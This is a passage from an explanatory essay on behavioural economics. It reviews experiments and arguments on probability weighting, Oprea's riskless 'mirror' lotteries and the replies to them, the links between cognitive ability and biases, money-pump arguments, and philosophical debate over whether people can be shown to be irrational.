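She shows all four attitudes to risk that prospect theory describes, without a special preference for any of them. The fit is rough, and the weight of 0.8 is only an illustration. The rule also leaves a 50 per cent chance at 50 per cent, whereas prospect theory gives it a weight of about 42 per cent for gains. Something else must therefore make people cautious about even bets.

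The pull can also produce the Allais choices, as long as it doesn't affect certain gains, which require no estimate. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the gamble offers a 99 per cent chance of at least 2,400 pounds, which she treats as 89.2 per cent, and a 33 per cent chance of 100 pounds more, which she treats as 36.4 per cent. She values the gamble at 0.892 × 2,400 + 0.364 × 100, or about 2,177 pounds, so she takes the certain 2,400. In the other choice, she values the 34 per cent chance of 2,400 pounds at 893 pounds and the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 at 910, so she chooses the larger prize.

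Leaning towards a default can be good statistics. Suppose that a person's impression of a quantity is the true value plus a random error with variance σ², and that the values she usually meets vary around the default with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, if both follow a bell curve, her best estimate puts this weight on the impression:

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the usual values have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and her errors have a standard deviation of 10, the weight on her own perception is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If the standard deviation of her errors doubles to 20 points, the weight falls to 0.5, and she treats 5 per cent as 27.5 per cent on average. The driver on a new route did best with the same kind of compromise. The economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford built a model of this kind, in which people perceive amounts of money imprecisely and choose as well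 as they can given those perceptions.

Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, argue that the noise arises when people work out how the quantities should affect what they do, not when they read them. Decisions can therefore be noisy even when the probability is printed on the page and nobody has to estimate it. The student sees 5 per cent and $100 clearly but has only a vague sense of the price they imply.

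The simple pull fails at the ends of the scale because it turns an impossible event into a 10 per cent chance, which isn't how people behave. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, avoid this by letting the precision of a person's impressions vary along the scale. They show that people must perceive probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1 to produce the curve that prospect theory describes, which bends in the middle but is accurate at both ends. They recovered this pattern of precision from data on choices between gambles and on the prices people put on them, without assuming it.

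They also found this pattern in experiments in which 86 people judged what percentage of the dots in a picture were a particular colour. This is good evidence that taste isn't the whole explanation, since liking or disliking risk can't make someone misjudge a percentage of dots. In a new experiment, Tong and colleagues showed people pictures whose percentages clustered around two values. People's expectations shifted to match the clusters, while their precision stayed highest near the ends of the scale. So the default people lean towards seems to depend on what they have recently seen.

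### Doubt as a measure of noise

If imprecise thinking causes the pull, people who find a problem harder should show a stronger pull. In 2023, Enke and Graeber proposed measuring this through cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether she has made the right decision. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, a 2024 paper with Oprea and Yang, they asked people how certain they were, in per cent, that a choice was their best one given their preferences and what they knew.

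Behavioural attenuation means responding too little to changes in the facts of a problem. When a probability rises by 10 points, a person who puts a weight of 0.8 on it responds as if it had risen by 8. The idea applies well beyond gambles. Gabaix and Graeber ask how much less coffee you should buy if the price goes up by 10 per cent. Most people can't say, so they will probably change their habits less than if they had worked it out.

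Gabaix and Graeber also offer a theory in which the difficulty of a decision depends on how many things matter and how evenly they matter. In their formula, a decision with two equally important and equally hard parts is twice as complex as a decision with one. If one part matters far more than the other, the decision is only a little more complex than the main part alone, because a person can concentrate on the main part. They tested the theory on decisions about saving and spending over time. When a problem's predicted complexity was higher, people found it harder, took longer, made larger errors and responded less to changes in the figures.

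Doubt is a less reliable sign of error when the decision involves risk. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they weren't fully confident in particular choices. For half of the choices between gambles, people gave their highest rating to the explanation that the option they had picked was risky. Their top-rated explanations suggested that they might have chosen badly in only 22 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for similar problems without risk. Using the question from *Behavioral Attenuation* raised the figure for gambles to 38 per cent.

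A person who takes a 50 per cent chance of $30 may well say she is 60 per cent confident in her choice because she might win nothing, not because she doubts her arithmetic. Bernheim and colleagues also found that people who were less confident about gambles responded more strongly to changes in the figures, the reverse of attenuation, which did appear in their riskless problems. Self-reported doubt therefore supports the noisy-thinking account better for problems such as saving and spending than for the choices about risk that prospect theory was designed to explain.

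### Gambles with the risk taken out

Oprea looked for errors more directly. He asked people to put a price on a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside, so the set offered a 90 per cent chance of $25. In the version he called a "mirror", the computer paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100. This set then paid $22.50 for certain, so pricing it at anything else was a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

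Each person went down a list, choosing on every row between the boxes and a sum of money that rose by $1 with each row. The row where they switched to the money showed the price they put on the boxes. In the main experiment, 184 people did this for 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, in random order. Oprea also ran several variations, and 673 people took part across all the experiments.

People priced the mirrors much as they priced the lotteries. They overvalued the set in which 10 boxes contained $25 and undervalued the set with 90, and did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. On average, this fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

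Loss aversion also appeared in the mirrors, about 80 per cent as strong as in the lotteries. In these tasks, half the boxes contained a gain and half a loss of $10 or $15, and people said how large the gain had to be for them to accept the set instead of nothing. A mirror with 50 boxes of +$14 and 50 of −$10 pays $2 for certain, so fear of losing can't explain why someone would turn it down.

People who showed the pattern strongly in the mirrors also tended to show it strongly in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came purely from risk preferences, people would show it in the lotteries but not in the mirrors, and only 14 per cent did. Another 59 per cent showed it at least as strongly in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Valuations also changed about four times as much when Oprea had people state a price instead of working down a list as they did when he removed the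 risk.

Oprea concluded that the classic patterns are largely mistakes, so they tell economists little about how people feel about risk and shouldn't guide policy. The distinction matters in practice. Suppose someone pays $14 for insurance against a 5 per cent chance of losing $100. If she hates the thought of the loss, the insurance is worth the price to her. If she has misjudged the expected loss, which is $5, she is overpaying by $9, and a regulator might reasonably step in.

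### Did people know the mirrors were safe?

This conclusion depends on whether people understood that the mirrors involved no risk. Before starting, Oprea's participants answered four questions about a set of boxes, half containing $16 and half empty, first for the mirror and then for the lottery. The mirror pays $8 for certain, while the lottery pays either $16 or nothing. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-examined these answers in a 2025 comment, which Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75 per cent of people had made at least one error. Among the rest, the median price of every mirror was equal or very close to what it paid, while the median prices of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

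The critics also counted people who put a higher price on a 10 per cent chance of $25 than on a 90 per cent chance. About 3 per cent of people had done this in earlier experiments, compared with 21 per cent in Oprea's. Even among his participants who had answered every question correctly, 12.4 per cent did so.

Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. On a scale from $0 to $25, someone who answers at random gives $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and too little for a 90 per cent chance. Now imagine two groups pricing mirrors, which pay a lottery's expected value for certain. In one group, everyone gives a weighted average of the right price (0.8) and $12.50 (0.2). In the other, four people in five give exactly the right price and the fifth picks a number at random. Both groups give the same price on average.

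| | 10 boxes of $25 | 90 boxes of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the mirror pays | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| Everyone leans: mean price | $4.50 | $20.50 |
| Everyone leans: median price | $4.50 | $20.50 |
| One in five guesses: mean price | $4.50 | $20.50 |
| One in five guesses: median price | $2.50 | $22.50 |

The means are identical, so a researcher who looks only at means can't tell whether everybody miscalculates a little or a few people aren't paying attention. The medians differ, which is why much of the dispute was about whether to use means or medians.

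In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) defended using the mean. Among people who had made no errors on the questions, the mean prices of the mirrors still departed from the correct amounts in the direction predicted by prospect theory in every task. About three-quarters of the wrong prices lay in that direction for both mirrors and lotteries, and the correlation between the two remained about as strong. He argued that the median happened to fall at the one point in the distribution where mirrors and lotteries looked different.

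This shows that some of the people who understood the questions still misprice mirrors, but not why. If people guessed at random between $0 and $25, nine guesses in ten would be too high for the set with 10 full boxes, and three in four for the set with 25. Careless guessing alone would therefore produce mostly errors in the direction prospect theory predicts. According to *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025), the critics' revised comment of July 2025 extends this point to the correlation between errors in the two halves of the experiment, since anyone who guesses in both halves will show large errors in both.

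Oprea's argument about the questions themselves is better. He designed them to teach people, who could try again until they were right. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions, and only 10 per cent of people treated the mirror as a lottery every time. He thinks that people who make many errors are mostly those who make little effort, and that low effort is one of the effects of complexity.

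To some extent, the two sides give different names to the same behaviour. Oprea and Simonsohn agreed that random error can look like a distorted view of probabilities, and that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to it. They disagreed about how much random error there was in the experiments that had supported prospect theory for decades.

When people choose between just two options, random choices don't look like a preference for long shots. If people choose at random between $2.50 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of $25, half will take each. In an experiment by George Wu with choices of this type, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with real lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors, which pay a lottery's average value for certain. But Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices with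 lotteries and mirrors.

### An old finding or a refutation?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that people can show the pattern without risk but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had written in 1979 that the departures from expected utility it describes "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They had also based the theory on general facts about perception, such as that people judge brightness, loudness and temperature by change rather than by absolute level. On Wakker's reading, finding the pattern in a riskless task therefore confirms the theory. Wakker argued that a preference about risk is still a preference about risk when it resembles other preferences, just as humans are still human though they share most of their genes with other apes.

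Wakker is right about the 1979 article, and Oprea's results leave prospect theory's predictions intact. But later economists often treated probability weighting and loss aversion as tastes to be respected, and Oprea was arguing against that view. The literature had never settled the matter, and in 2005 the behavioural economist Colin Camerer described it as an open question whether loss aversion was an error of judgement or a real preference.

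Treating the distortions as errors also gives prospect theory a new use. Wakker and two colleagues showed in 2001 how to estimate the distortions in a person's choices and correct for them, which gives a better guide to what the person wants. An adviser could use this method to choose insurance for someone who overweights small risks. It works only if the distortions are errors. If the person truly minds small risks that much, the correction will remove part of that person's actual preferences.

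### Checking each choice

In March 2026 Bernheim and colleagues reported the most thorough test so far, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In their basic task, people chose between a guaranteed sum and a chance of winning $30. The guaranteed sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the guaranteed sum half the time. Riskless versions of the task replaced the gamble with a fixed payment that people had to calculate, such as 80 per cent of $30.

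In some conditions, before choosing, people also entered the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it would pay for each option, which showed whether they understood that particular problem. Another experiment, with 1,200 new people, copied Oprea's format, in which the riskless payment is the average of all the tickets in a bag. Half of them saw a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The table gives the share of choices that went to the certain sum, or to its counterpart in the riskless tasks, where 50 per cent means no systematic lean.

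| Condition or group | Gambles | Riskless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the tables after all the choices | 76% | 64% |
| Filled in the tables before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, no errors on the opening questions | 81% | 49% |
| Oprea's format, some errors on the opening questions | 75% | 58% |

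People avoided the gambles about equally often in every condition. In the riskless tasks, the preference for the "safe" option mostly disappeared once people understood the task. People who filled in the tables beforehand described a fixed payment as a gamble in about one riskless task in eight. In those cases they chose the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when they recognised that there was no risk. They had applied their usual caution about gambles to a fixed payment.

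The last two rows also count against Oprea's view that errors on the opening questions simply identify people who make little effort. If such people took the same shortcuts everywhere, those who answered correctly should also have leaned less in the gambles, but they leaned slightly more. People also reported thinking differently about the two kinds of task. In one experiment, 82 per cent said they had done some arithmetic for the riskless tasks, but only 48 per cent said so for the gambles.

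Bernheim and colleagues found the same thing for a problem related to the Allais problem. When they cut the chances of winning to a fifth in both options, people became 15 percentage points more likely to choose the larger prize in the condition with tables before each choice. In the riskless versions, the change was only 6 points.

So a taste for safety remains a plausible explanation of why people turn down small gambles, and the resemblance between gambles and mirrors is weak evidence against it. But Bernheim and colleagues haven't shown that the choices about gambles are free of error. They say that finding no mistake doesn't prove there is none, and many of the mistakes in the riskless tasks didn't show up in their own tables. Their gambles also involved no losses, so loss aversion needs a separate test. Even with the reminder, people chose the smaller payment in 27 per cent of the riskless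 tasks, though these mistakes didn't follow the direction that prospect theory predicts.

Risk can also make a problem harder to think about, in which case riskless versions will understate people's errors. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa studied people bidding for a company without knowing whether its value was high or low. Suppose the firm is equally likely to be worth $20 or $120 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid that at least matches his value. A $20 bid succeeds only if the firm is worth $20 to him, and then earns $10. A $120 bid always succeeds, but loses $90 on the low-value firm and gains $60 on the high-value one, so the lower bid is clearly better.

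In another version, the buyer faced one firm of each kind and sent the same bid to both. The arithmetic is the same, but people were much more likely to avoid plainly inferior bids. They seem to find it harder to reason about possible outcomes than about certain ones. Bernheim and colleagues' riskless tasks can't detect this kind of error, because it arises only when there is risk.

### The cognitive turn

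These experiments are part of a wider change in economics. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, classified the behavioural papers published in the five leading economics journals from 2000 to 2023. The share on bounded rationality in individual decisions doubled, rising by 20 percentage points, and the growth began in the mid-2010s. Economists who found an unusual choice used to ask what utility function would explain it. Enke says they now first ask what limit on thinking produced it, and whether the same limit produces odd results elsewhere.

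Enke groups the ways people simplify problems into five types. People approximate, which leads to attenuation; they judge by comparison; they judge by analogy; they give too much weight to whatever stands out or comes to mind; and they place a lower value on options they find hard to evaluate. He admits that this replaces a long list of anomalies with a shorter list of simplifications, and that nobody has yet derived the shorter list from a single theory.

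These explanations are close to Simon's, since they begin with people's limited capacity to process information. In the noisy-thinking models, people also use that capacity well. But these economists mostly still assume that people try to maximize utility, and they measure errors against that standard, as Kahneman and Tversky did. They say less about Gigerenzer's question of whether a simple rule succeeds in the world. The student who pays $14 for the long shot may be handling her uncertainty sensibly, even though a casino can make money from her.

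Enke has no doubt that many patterns in behavioural economics are real preferences, richer than the standard model allows. Neither bounded rationality nor bounded irrationality is the right description of those patterns. A student who knows that the 5 per cent chance is worth $5 on average, but pays $14 for it because she enjoys a week of hoping, has made no error and hit no limit. Telling her the average wouldn't change what she pays, though it would help a student who had been guessing.

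Some people may have no definite preference. Enke asks his readers whether they would prefer a 30 per cent chance of $120 or an 85 per cent chance of $40. These pay $36 and $34 on average, but a reader must still decide how much she minds the first option's greater risk of getting nothing. Some of Bernheim and colleagues' participants said that they lacked confidence because they were nearly indifferent or weren't sure what they ought to care about. If a person has never settled how much a chance is worth to her, a psychologist has no correct answer to compare hers with.

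## Do more intelligent people make fewer errors, and what do the errors cost?

When researchers disagree about the right answer to a problem, they can check whether people who reason well elsewhere tend to give the answer a norm requires. If they do, that is some evidence that the norm fits the problem. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, the psychologists from whom Kahneman borrowed the names for his two systems of thinking, tested this idea for years and summarized their results in a 2000 article. They studied university students and usually measured ability by scores on the SAT, an American admissions test that correlates highly with intelligence tests.

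In one study of nearly 530 students, the abler ones did better on every task:

| What the student had to do | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judge whether an argument is logically valid, even if its conclusion is hard to believe | 0.41 |
| Trust a large survey over one person's vivid story | 0.38 |
| Rate the quality of an argument, whatever one's own opinion | 0.37 |
| Judge from a table of counts whether two things go together | 0.24 |
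| Test an explanation by changing one thing at a time | 0.22 |
| Not judge a decision more harshly because a better outcome is easy to imagine | 0.21 |
| Judge a decision by what was known at the time, not by how it turned out | 0.17 |
| All seven combined | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.4 means that a student who scores one standard deviation above average on the SAT typically scores 0.4 standard deviations above average on the task. The combined score correlates more strongly with the SAT than any single task does because a student's random slips on different tasks partly cancel out. Ability was almost unrelated to two other errors, overconfidence and the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions.

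Stanovich and West gave the Linda problem to 150 students, and 121 of them broke the conjunction rule. These 121 averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who didn't, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Even so, 56 per cent of the students in the top quarter for ability made the mistake. When the researchers asked for counts of women instead of probabilities, the difference in ability between those who made the mistake and those who didn't largely disappeared.

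Wason's puzzle about testing a rule gave a similar result. In a version about travel destinations, only 17 of 214 students chose the right cards, and those 17 averaged 1,270 on the SAT, against 1,187 for the others. In a version about whether people drinking beer were over 21, two-thirds chose correctly, and their average was only 36 points higher than the others'. Most people know without using logic that they should check the beer drinker and the person under 21. Stanovich and West concluded that ability matters most when intuition and logic give different answers.

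### Can ability show which norm is right?

Critics such as Gigerenzer say that people who pick the feminist bank teller are making an intelligent guess about what the question means. Stanovich and West replied that, if so, more able students should make that guess more often, but they make it less often. They found a similar pattern in the disease problem when each student answered both versions. Most students chose the same programme both times, and they had higher ability scores than those who switched. Both results make it harder to defend the usual answers as a sign of intelligence.

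But the method can also count against a norm. In the taxi problem and in a medical problem like the one that most of the Harvard doctors got wrong, students who relied on the witness or the test result had higher SAT scores than those whose answers were close to Bayes' rule. The Allais problem gave no support to the norm either. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky had shown people written arguments for Savage's position and for Allais's. People found Allais's argument at least as convincing, and they didn't tend to change their answers to follow the independence axiom. Savage's own test of a principle was whether people accepted it after careful thought, so this result counts against the axiom.

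The journal printed the 2000 article with comments from other researchers, several of whom rejected the method. Jonathan Baron argued that norms come from analysing a problem, regardless of who agrees with them. People don't revise arithmetic, for example, because two drops of water added to two drops can make one puddle. Peter Ayton compared the method to an election that gives extra votes to people with high IQs.

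Ralph Hertwig pointed out that most eight-year-olds in a classic study by Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget knew that a set of pictures contained more flowers than primulas. Most undergraduates break the same rule, the conjunction rule, in the Linda problem. In another study, 65 per cent of second graders followed the rule in problems like Linda's, compared with 43 per cent of sixth graders. The study's explanation was that older children rely more on resemblance, probably because they have learned more stereotypes. Hertwig's examples show that ability isn't the only thing that affects whether people follow the rule, but they don't explain why abler students of the same age do better.

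Ulrich Hoffrage objected to how Stanovich and West scored the taxi problem. They counted any answer between 30 and 70 per cent as Bayesian, so someone who ignored the base rate and subtracted the witness's error rate from his success rate would have answered 60 per cent and been counted as Bayesian.

Kahneman thought the method worked only for problems of medium difficulty. He argued that nobody combines a base rate with new evidence by intuition, so students without training in statistics have to choose between the two numbers in the taxi problem, and the abler ones choose the more plausible number. He may well be right, but then a defender of a norm can cite abler people's answers when they agree with it and call the problem too hard when they don't. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of difficulty, such as whether abler people reach the Bayesian answer once they have learned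 how to calculate it.

### Errors that intelligence doesn't prevent

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven further studies in which many of the best-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These biases included the conjunction error, framing, anchoring, base-rate neglect, the sunk-cost effect (sticking with something because one has already paid for it) and the preference for certainty behind the Allais problem. People with higher ability did avoid some errors, such as guessing X only 70 per cent of the time when X comes up 70 per cent of the time.

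The earlier studies had found that more able students did better on the Linda problem and the disease problem. The results differ mainly because of the study design. In the earlier studies, each student saw both statements about Linda, or both versions of the disease problem, and could notice the conflict. When each person sees only one version, nothing prompts them to apply the rule. Kahneman had made this point in his 2000 comment and added that much of life resembles the second design, because questions usually come one at a time. For example, a surgeon may tell a patient an operation's survival rate without also giving the death rate.

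More intelligent people seem to be better at applying a rule once they notice it's relevant, but not much better at noticing. This fits the bounded-irrationality prediction that they will catch more of their errors but still make many. However, a zero correlation between intelligence and errors could arise because everyone makes the same mistake or because the norm is wrong.

The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, by Stanovich's group, reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tasks that test probabilistic and scientific reasoning. If both scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.3, about 40 per cent of people with above-average intelligence will be below average at the reasoning task. With the correlation of 0.55 for the combined score in the student study, just under a third will be. More intelligent people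 therefore tend to reason better on these tasks, but the measured strength of the link depends partly on how many tasks the researcher combines.

Stanovich and West argue that intelligence tests don't measure rationality, so psychologists need a separate test for it. *The Rationality Quotient*, by Stanovich, West and Toplak, describes one, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. An intelligence test consists of problems with undisputed answers. The new test covers reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, the knowledge this reasoning requires, and how well people avoid "miserly" thinking, which means settling for whatever answer takes the least effort.

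A much shorter measure, the Cognitive Reflection Test, contains the bat-and-ball puzzle and others like it. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that it predicted people's errors well even after they had allowed for intelligence and other abilities. They think this is because it measures whether people bother to check an answer, which intelligence tests don't. Some of the overlap is unsurprising because the puzzles resemble the tasks they predict. Stanovich et al. (2013) report that intelligence also has very little relation to the size of people's "myside bias", their tendency to favour their own side.

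Scoring a rationality test means taking a side in the dispute about norms. Test takers may lose points for choosing the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem, or for reading meaning into a surgeon's choice of words, though Gigerenzer would defend both answers.

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman tested a representative sample of American adults for 17 biases, including loss aversion, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy, twice, nearly three years apart. The median person showed 10 of the 17. People who showed some biases also tended to show others, and the number of biases a person showed was fairly stable over time. Passing lapses of attention would not produce either pattern.

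### The money pump

None of this shows that the errors do any harm. David Hardman, another of the commentators in 2000, complained that Stanovich and West had not shown that following the norms brings any benefit outside the laboratory. The usual argument for such a benefit is the money pump, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and applies to people with circular preferences.

Suppose a woman is choosing between three phones. X has the best camera and a battery that lasts 8 hours, Y has the second-best camera and lasts 9 hours, and Z has the worst camera and lasts 10. She goes by the camera unless one battery lasts at least two hours longer, in which case she goes by the battery. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. She owns X and will pay $5 for any phone she likes better, so a trader makes her three offers:

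| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Her reason | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and $5 | Z | The battery lasts two hours longer | $5 |
| 2 | Z and $5 | Y | The camera is better | $10 |
| 3 | Y and $5 | X | The camera is better | $15 |

She now has her original phone and $15 less, and the trader can repeat the exchanges. Each exchange looked like an improvement to her, and she followed the same simple rule throughout.

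Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for evidence that this happens to real people. They found 107 articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with intransitive preferences, screened them by title and abstract, and read in full only those that seemed to test the risk. None described a person who had lost money repeatedly in this way, but the result shows that hardly anyone had looked for a money pump. Gigerenzer later described the articles as over 100 studies that reported violations of transitivity, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it was.

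Their evidence on preference reversals is more informative, because a few researchers had acted as the trader. Suppose someone prefers ticket A, which offers a good chance of a small prize, to ticket B, which offers a small chance of a large one, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, exchange it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket.

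Arkes and colleagues found four articles, out of 1,036 on the subject, that tested whether people lost money like this. In one experiment, a third of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of such trades and fell below 5 per cent after nine. In another, only 2 of 54 people still showed reversals after three rounds. In the third, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1. In the fourth, reversals stayed as common, but each one cost people 39 per cent less on average.

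People can lose money through incoherent choices, but most soon stop making them when a trader keeps taking their money. They learn less reliably without a trader. Preference reversals became much rarer over five rounds of one auction experiment, but Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money. Thaler's point about practice also applies here, since someone who buys a house based on inconsistent preferences won't get many chances to correct them.

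Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look, a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman had found much the same with real money, offering a $25 prize for a bet on rolls of a die. The error does cost people money, but the amount may be small. Suppose people could win $10 by betting on a statement about Linda. If the chance that she is a bank teller is 5 per cent and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4 per cent, the wrong bet costs 10 cents on average.

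### Can inconsistency be harmless, or even useful?

Consistent beliefs can be disastrous. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 per cent sure that it does, which is consistent because the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. A similar belief in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment, leading to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

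Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether people with more consistent beliefs also have more accurate ones. They asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, how common prostate cancer is, how often the PSA test for it is right, and what a positive result means. They then checked whether each person's answers were consistent under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs also didn't explain whether they had taken the test, so the study provides little evidence of how much inconsistent beliefs harmed them.

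Some inconsistent choices are sensible. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. Adding a second apple changes his choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard consistency rule, but his choices make sense because he wants to leave something for the others. In a study of more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. The researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, but this is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because average earnings measure success only for people who want to maximize them.

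Arkes and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or they may have looked for them, found nothing and never published.

### Do consistent people do better in life?

Another kind of study compares people instead of following a particular mistake. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, each equally likely to be the only one that paid out. The price of putting money in each account changed with each decision. If a person picks one division when she could have afforded another, and later picks the second when she could have had the first with money to spare, her choices are circular, like the phone buyer's, and no fixed set of preferences can explain both.

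The researchers scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the average was 0.88. In 2014 they reported that, among people with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

Greater decision-making competence is also associated with better outcomes. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 adults seven tasks on framing, sunk costs, overconfidence, consistency in judging risks and other topics. People who did better reported fewer bad events that sensible decisions might have prevented. The correlation was about 0.3, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and social background. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne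 et al., 2021) cites later work linking low competence to bankruptcy in adults and an earlier study linking it to delinquency in teenagers. Stango and Zinman found that people with more biases were worse off, financially and by their own account of their lives, even when compared with people of similar cognitive ability and income.

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and luck, family and health could explain much of the rest. Nor does the correlation establish that inconsistency causes the bad outcomes. Money worries may make it harder for people to concentrate on a researcher's questions, and careful people may both answer surveys attentively and pay their bills on time. Controlling for income and education rules out some of these explanations, but researchers can't control for traits they haven't measured.

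Even if better decisions cause better outcomes, consistency may not be the part that matters. Several of the seven competence tasks measure accuracy instead, such as whether people know how often they are right. In the Dutch experiment, a person who always put equal amounts in both accounts would score a perfect 1, as would a person who always put everything in the cheaper account. Both are simple rules of the kind Gigerenzer recommends, and neither requires calculating expected utility, so the score doesn't distinguish a careful maximizer from someone who keeps to a sensible habit.

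The two bodies of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. Arkes and colleagues found little sign that a particular contradiction costs a person money unless somebody sets out to exploit it. Choi and colleagues found that people who contradict themselves more are also poorer. Both findings can be true if inconsistency in an experiment is a symptom of poor attention, weak numeracy or muddled goals, and these problems, rather than the contradictions themselves, make people poorer.

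But the Dutch result counts against the stronger claim that consistency is unrelated to how well people decide. To find out whether consistency itself improves people's outcomes, researchers would have to train some people to be consistent, leave others untrained, and compare their finances years later.

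## What does each framing imply about human intelligence?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational, because the norms psychologists use to mark people wrong come from human judgment. If Cohen was right, bounded irrationality can't accurately describe normal human minds. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with 29 comments, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky, Peter Wason and Lola Lopes.

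Another of the commentators, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructed the argument before attacking it:

1. People justify norms of reasoning by their intuitions about particular inferences. The right norms are the simplest principles that fit most of those intuitions, with a few exceptions allowed.
2. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to find the simplest principles that fit the same intuitions.
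3. Both theories fit the same data in the same way, so they are the same theory.
4. The underlying ability of normal people therefore always matches the norms.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. Stich compares Cohen's view of these mistakes to a linguist's view of slips of the tongue. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence, but that doesn't show she has the wrong grammar.

Someone who picks the feminist bank teller and then agrees that a part can't be larger than the whole is, for Cohen, a competent reasoner who slipped. Kahneman would say much the same, that she gave her first thought without checking it. But most people made the same slip, and psychologists can predict it and warn people about it. Cohen's argument defends people's underlying ability without refuting the experimental results.

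Stich objected that people may differ in their underlying ability to reason, just as French and Korean speakers have different grammars. Cohen's method would then produce several sets of norms. He could say that each is right for the people who have it, or that the majority's is right, but Stich thought both answers absurd. Most people ignore regression to the mean, as the flight instructors did when they concluded that praise does harm, and nobody infers that ignoring it is correct.

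He proposed relying on experts instead. People who are at first baffled by regression learn to trust the statisticians over their own reaction. That fairly describes how students accept correction, but it doesn't help when the experts disagree, as Savage and Allais did. Gigerenzer recalls two more such disagreements. The decision theorist Isaac Levi argued in 1983 that using the share of Blue cabs in the taxi problem was itself the fallacy. Lopes had pointed out in 1981 that someone might refuse to bet on one coin toss that pays $2,000 or costs $1,000, yet accept 100 such bets, which together carry less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money. This pair of choices violates expected utility theory if she would refuse the single bet however much she had already won or lost. Lopes thought the short run and the long run really are different, while Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended the theory.

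### Would evolution have made people rational?

Stich found hints of another defence of human reason, based on natural selection, in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. True beliefs help animals survive, so evolution should favour ways of thinking that produce them, and those ways of thinking are rational.

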